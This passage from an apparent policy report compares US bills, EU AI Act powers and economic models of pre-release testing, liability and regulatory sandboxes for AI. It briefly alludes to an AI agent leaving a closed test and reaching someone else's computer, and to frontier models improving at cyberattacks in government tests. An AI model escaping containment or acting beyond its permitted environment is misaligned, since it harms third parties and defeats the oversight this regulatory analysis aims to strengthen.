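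Their account of slow learning has one serious weakness, which they acknowledge. Drug law advanced partly through disasters, and the country recovered from each one. If the first disaster with a frontier model is very large, there may be no good way to recover. That risk is an argument for adopting strict rules before anyone knows how to write them well.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

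| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | Approval required before release | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Binding standards, and power to block a release |
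| Stage in December 2026 | New bill | Revised bill | Discussion draft |

The MONITOR Act is the closest of the three bills to drug approval, since a company would need permission to release an advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Its original version had bipartisan support when Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced it in July, but Obernolte, the Republican who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision. SAFE AI is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its one Republican backer.

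Of the proposals, SAFE AI also deals most directly with METR's objection, because government staff would test a model before the company's own employees used it. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models harmed third parties through actions nobody intended, as could have happened to the software project in AISI's test.

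The draft has two practical problems, delay and a shortage of staff. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Between April and November 2026, the best result in AISI's tests rose from three successes in ten on a weak network to twelve in twelve on a strong one. If an evaluator costs $300,000 a year, including computing, CAISI's present budget would pay for about 33 evaluators to cover every frontier developer and new model. The independent organisations in the other two bills would ease the shortage, but the government would then depend on outsiders for the evidence behind its decision to block a model.

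### The EU's powers over general models

The European Union's AI Act already puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category that it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a crude but workable answer to Carpenter and Ezell's question about what to regulate. A company can count operations before training starts, although the count doesn't show what the model will be able to do.

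The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers go well beyond AISI's. But a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval, so the Commission has to find a problem and act on it, whereas the MONITOR Act would require the company to get permission first.

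The act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Lawyers could disagree about whether the exclusion still applies when an agent leaves a closed test and reaches someone else's computer.

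## Economic models of when to test before release

The bills before Congress would require testing a powerful AI model before its public release. A government could instead let a company release the model and make the company pay for any harm that follows, an approach known as *liability*. Economists were comparing liability with safety rules decades before chatbots became a concern. More recently, they have built economic models in which companies and regulators learn about a product by trying it out.

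### Liability or safety rules

Liability is attractive because a company usually knows its product better than any official. If the company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it has reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and the government doesn't need to work out which precautions those are.

Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

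His companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), turns ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit into a formula. If a company could cause harm h, owns assets y and would face a lawsuit with probability q, it expects an accident to cost it

q × (h or y, whichever is smaller).

Suppose a company could do €100 million of harm but owns only €20 million, and its victims would sue half the time. An accident would cost it €10 million on average, so it will spend on safety as if the harm were only €10 million.

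Courts can make up for missing lawsuits by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains that if only one victim in four sues, damages of four times the harm restore the company's incentive. But higher damages don't help if the company can't pay them. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, although these costs arise only when someone has suffered harm.

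The regulator in Shavell's model knows the average danger across companies but not the danger each one poses, so it sets the same standard for all. Under regulation alone, the safest companies take too much care and the most dangerous take too little. Shavell concludes that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability, setting the minimum standard lower than it would be under regulation alone and using liability to push the riskier companies to do more. Liability alone is enough only if every company can pay in full and is certain to be sued for any harm it does.

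By these criteria, liability works fairly well for driverless taxis. Someone hit by a Waymo can find out whose car it was, and Alphabet can pay. A job applicant rarely knows that a program rejected her, so she is unlikely to sue. No company could pay for a pandemic that its model helped to start. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for hiring tools and frontier models than for taxis.

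### How many people should try it first

In Shavell's basic model, companies know exactly how dangerous they are. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume instead that nobody knows how much harm a new AI product will do, and that its developer is at least as optimistic as the rest of society.

Their model has one developer, N identical households and two periods. In the early period, the developer can sell to everyone or only to a trial group. In the later period, after any trial results arrive, it can sell to everyone or withdraw the product. Each user benefits from the product, but their use of it may harm everyone else, for example by making fraud easier.

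If m people take part in a trial, the chance that it gives an answer is (m/k)^a, where k is the number of participants that guarantees an answer and a is between 0 and 1. When a is 0.5, a trial needs four times as many people to double that chance.

The best size depends on L, the ratio of the trial's benefit to its cost:

L = expected later gain per person if the trial is informative ÷ expected net loss now per trial user.

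Guerreiro and colleagues also weight the later gain by how much the later period matters relative to the early one. The examples here count both periods equally.

Suppose a product is worth €20 to each user. Society thinks there is a 20% chance that it is harmless and an 80% chance that each user causes €37.50 of harm to other people, for a net loss of €17.50. Selling it untested would lose €10 per user on average. If a trial reveals which kind of product it is, the government can allow it only if it is harmless. The expected later gain is 20% of €20, or €4 per person. Dividing this by the €10 loss gives an L of 0.4.

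Each extra participant adds the same cost but raises the chance of an answer by less than the one before. The trial should grow until an extra person costs as much as the information is worth, which happens when

m = k(aLN/k)^(1/(1 − a)).

If the formula gives more than k, the trial stops at k, since more people would add nothing. When a is 0.5 and only a trial on the whole population guarantees an answer (k = N), the formula simplifies to m = N(L/2)². The table gives the results for this and other cases.

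| L | a | Participants who guarantee an answer | Best trial | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Everyone | 4% of people | 20% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Everyone | 25% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% of people | 10% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Everyone | 0.004% | 0.01% |

In a city of a million people, the 4% trial has 40,000 users. It costs €400,000 and has a 20% chance of producing an answer worth €4 million, so its average gain is €800,000. A trial four times as large would have a 40% chance of producing an answer, but its cost and average gain would both be €1.6 million.

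The best trial is larger in the third row than in the first, even though trials in the third row are more revealing, because it is worth recruiting 10% of the population to get an answer that is certain.

### Why liability fails when developers are optimistic

Without regulation, the developer collects €20 from each user while others suffer harm. If the developer suffers none of the harm, it sells to everyone at once. If it suffers some, it may run a trial, but it will test on more people than it should, because it ignores most of the harm to others and expects less harm in the first place. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real case of a developer holding back from a full release.

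Liability makes a developer take harm to others into account, but it doesn't correct the developer's optimism about its product. If a developer must pay for all the harm and agrees with society that the product has a 20% chance of being harmless, it chooses the 4% trial. If it puts that chance at 30%, its own L is 0.96 and it tests on 23% of people. By society's estimate, that trial costs €2.3 million and gains €1.9 million. A developer that puts the chance at 47% skips the trial and sells to everyone, because it doesn't expect to owe enough in damages to wipe out its profit.

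The government could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But to produce a trial of the right size, the tax would have to be higher for more optimistic developers. Officials can't observe a developer's beliefs, and every developer would have reason to pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limiting the size of the trial and requiring an official decision before full release. The government allows at most 40,000 users, studies the results, then either approves the product for everyone or orders its withdrawal. Officials don't need to know what the developer believes, because any developer at least as optimistic as society wants a trial at least that large and so recruits up to the limit. The rule also works when companies can't pay damages greater than their sales revenue, a problem that weakens liability even if everyone agrees about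 the risk.

This result is narrower than it sounds. If a developer is more pessimistic than the government, a limit can't make it run a larger trial than it wants. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that a tax could also work if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong trial size, though such a tax would effectively be a limit.

More importantly, they measure success by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the true chance that the product is harmless is 30%, as the developer believes, the government's 4% trial is far too small. The model shows how a government can put its judgement into effect, not whether that judgement is better than the company's. Officials who want to please an industry, or who fear blame for an accident, could use the same powers to approve too much or too little.

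### When release can't be undone

Guerreiro and colleagues represent an irreversible release by giving the later period no weight. A trial then has no value, because nobody can act on what it reveals, so the best choice is not to run one. The government should allow the product if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, and otherwise forbid it.

This describes a developer that publishes a model's weights, because it can't publish them to only 4% of the public and later take them back. It fits less well when the harm is permanent but the release can be reversed. If a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian, nobody can undo the death, but the city can still keep thousands of other taxis off the road. A smaller trial of the taxis is still worth running. If the possible harm in the example doubled to €75 per user, L would fall to 0.1 and the best trial size would fall from 40,000 people to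 2,500.

The result also applies only to trials on the public. A laboratory test that exposes nobody is still valuable when release is permanent, because the developer learns what the test found before deciding whether to release. Guerreiro and colleagues mention expert testing before release but leave it out of their model.

### Experiments before and after release

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) includes tests before release. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society. The company pays for experiments that harm nobody, then either releases the product or gives up. More evidence arrives while the product is on sale. The company and the regulator see the same results and always agree on the probability that the product is good.

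An ideal planner would use three cut-offs. For example, it might abandon the product if that probability fell to 20%, release it if the probability reached 80%, and withdraw it later if the probability dropped to 50%. The cut-off for withdrawal is never above the one for release, so evidence too weak to get a product approved can be strong enough to keep it on sale. The two cut-offs can differ because the planner can run another experiment before release without risk to the public, whereas withdrawal in this model is permanent and ends the supply of evidence.

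The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company:

- If the company captures all of the benefit, full liability is enough.
- If others receive a modest share, the regulator should set the ideal cut-offs for approval and withdrawal. It should add some liability, because the company would otherwise keep experimenting on poor prospects.
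- If others receive a large share, as with a vaccine, the company has too little reason to pay for experiments. The government should drop liability, and should approve more readily and withdraw more reluctantly than the ideal planner would.

American courts have ruled both ways on whether official approval should replace liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court shielded the maker of an FDA-approved medical device from claims under state law, but the next year it refused a drug maker the same protection.

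Liability is useful in this model, but not in that of Guerreiro and colleagues, because here the company and the regulator never disagree about the evidence. It is debatable which assumption fits AI better. OpenAI and AISI broadly agreed about how dangerous GPT-6.2 Astra could be in a cyberattack. But the decision to release it also depended on how well its safeguards would hold, which is what an optimistic developer is most likely to misjudge.

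### Who should look for the harm

A regulator may also have to decide whether to investigate a product itself or rely on the company to do so. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that divides fixed resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. The more it investigates, the less likely the product is to succeed. The regulator can also investigate, at a cost, but only once the product is on sale.

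Ideally, either the company or the regulator does most of the testing, depending on which can do it at lower cost. The company should do more when diverting staff to testing barely slows development, and the regulator should do more when it can measure the harm at low cost. If the company finds no harm, the regulator should always test too.

A company has no reason to investigate its product's harm if the regulator behaves ideally. When the expected harm is small, the regulator leaves a product on sale while its harm is unknown, so a company that discovers the harm only gets fined. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product while its harm is unknown, and the company would like to produce evidence that lifts the ban. But this regulator cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it investigates thoroughly enough only if the fines, which go to consumers, are as high as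 possible. Those fines take all the company's profit, so the company gains nothing by producing the evidence.

A government can make the company investigate only by accepting a less efficient regulator, with lower fines, a limited budget and the power to ban products without proof of harm. In one set of calculations by Figueroa and colleagues, a product is worth 2 units to society before counting harm. At an expected harm of 1.49, the company should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but under the best workable policy it spends nothing. At 1.65, distorting the regulator's decisions becomes worthwhile, and the company spends 38%, compared with an ideal of 43%.

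Competition reduces each company's effort further. In another example, a company with no rival devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigation. When two companies compete and luck has little effect on who wins the market, neither investigates. If luck matters a lot, each devotes about 31%, and the chance that at least one finds the harm rises to 52%.

Figueroa and colleagues assume that the company can't hide its findings, that nobody can easily modify the product, and that the regulator can't examine it before sale. All three assumptions often fail for AI. Cruise left out of its reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian, Waymo changed its cars' software remotely, and AISI tests models before release. Their warning still seems right that a company has little reason to look for problems if it can be punished for what it finds but not for failing to look. Selbst makes a similar objection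 to written assessments.

### Trials that mislead or can't be stopped

The 4% trial looks efficient partly because a is 0.5, which means that the earliest participants provide the most information. Guerreiro and colleagues also leave out fixed costs, so testing on at least a few people is always worthwhile in their model. But until a trial is large, the chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses grows almost in proportion to the number of uses, which corresponds to a value of a near 1. With a at 0.9, in the last row of the table, the best trial in a city of a million has 37 people and about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an answer, so the government would in practice be banning the product.

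Harms that develop slowly cause a different problem. In the model, early harm equals later harm on average, so early evidence is noisy but unbiased. But emotional dependence on a chatbot is probably weaker in the first month than in the third year, so a short trial would consistently understate it, no matter how many people took part.

Guerreiro and colleagues also consider products that harm their own users. If users overlook that harm, they pay as much as they would for a harmless product, and the developer has even less reason to hold the product back. A compulsory trial still works in theory, but only if officials measure the harm itself. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update measured what users liked, and an agency relying on that evidence would have approved the update.

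In the model, withdrawing a product costs nothing and removes it from every user. In practice, people come to rely on a product, as hospitals did on Epic's sepsis alerts. If half the trial users in the example kept the product after the government ordered its withdrawal, each participant would cost about €15 instead of €10, and the best trial would include just under 2% of people instead of 4%. A regulator that expects trouble withdrawing a product should therefore start with a smaller trial.

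### Europe's regulatory sandboxes

A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company test a product under official supervision before selling it widely. Britain's financial regulator introduced the idea in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted it, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. They see the EU's version, in Articles 57 and 60 of the AI Act, as close to the policy they recommend.

Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a plan to develop and test a system for a limited time. The authority can stop the testing if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. When the testing ends, the authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the act. A company that follows the plan in good faith is exempt from administrative fines but must still compensate anyone it harms. This partly keeps the combination of rules and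 liability that Shavell favoured.

Article 60 allows companies to test many high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. The company sends a plan to the market surveillance authority and can normally go ahead if it hears nothing for 30 days, unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended by up to six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and can leave at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, the condition that gives a trial its value in the model.

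Entering a sandbox or running a test under Article 60 is voluntary, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues propose a compulsory trial. The overconfident developers whom their policy is meant to restrain can therefore skip both. Neither leads to an official decision on release, and for most of the listed high-risk uses the provider then assesses its own system. California's permits for driverless cars are closer to the model, because a company must complete its tests and then obtain permission.

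The European system is also unfinished. The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties also moved this deadline to 2 August 2027. Companies have less reason to seek a sandbox's help in meeting the high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027.

The rules on consent and test length protect participants but limit what a test can find. If Amsterdam had needed consent to score welfare applications, the applicants most afraid of a wrongful investigation might have refused, and the city would have learned least about them. Even a full year would have been too short to count the interval cancers in the Swedish mammography trial.
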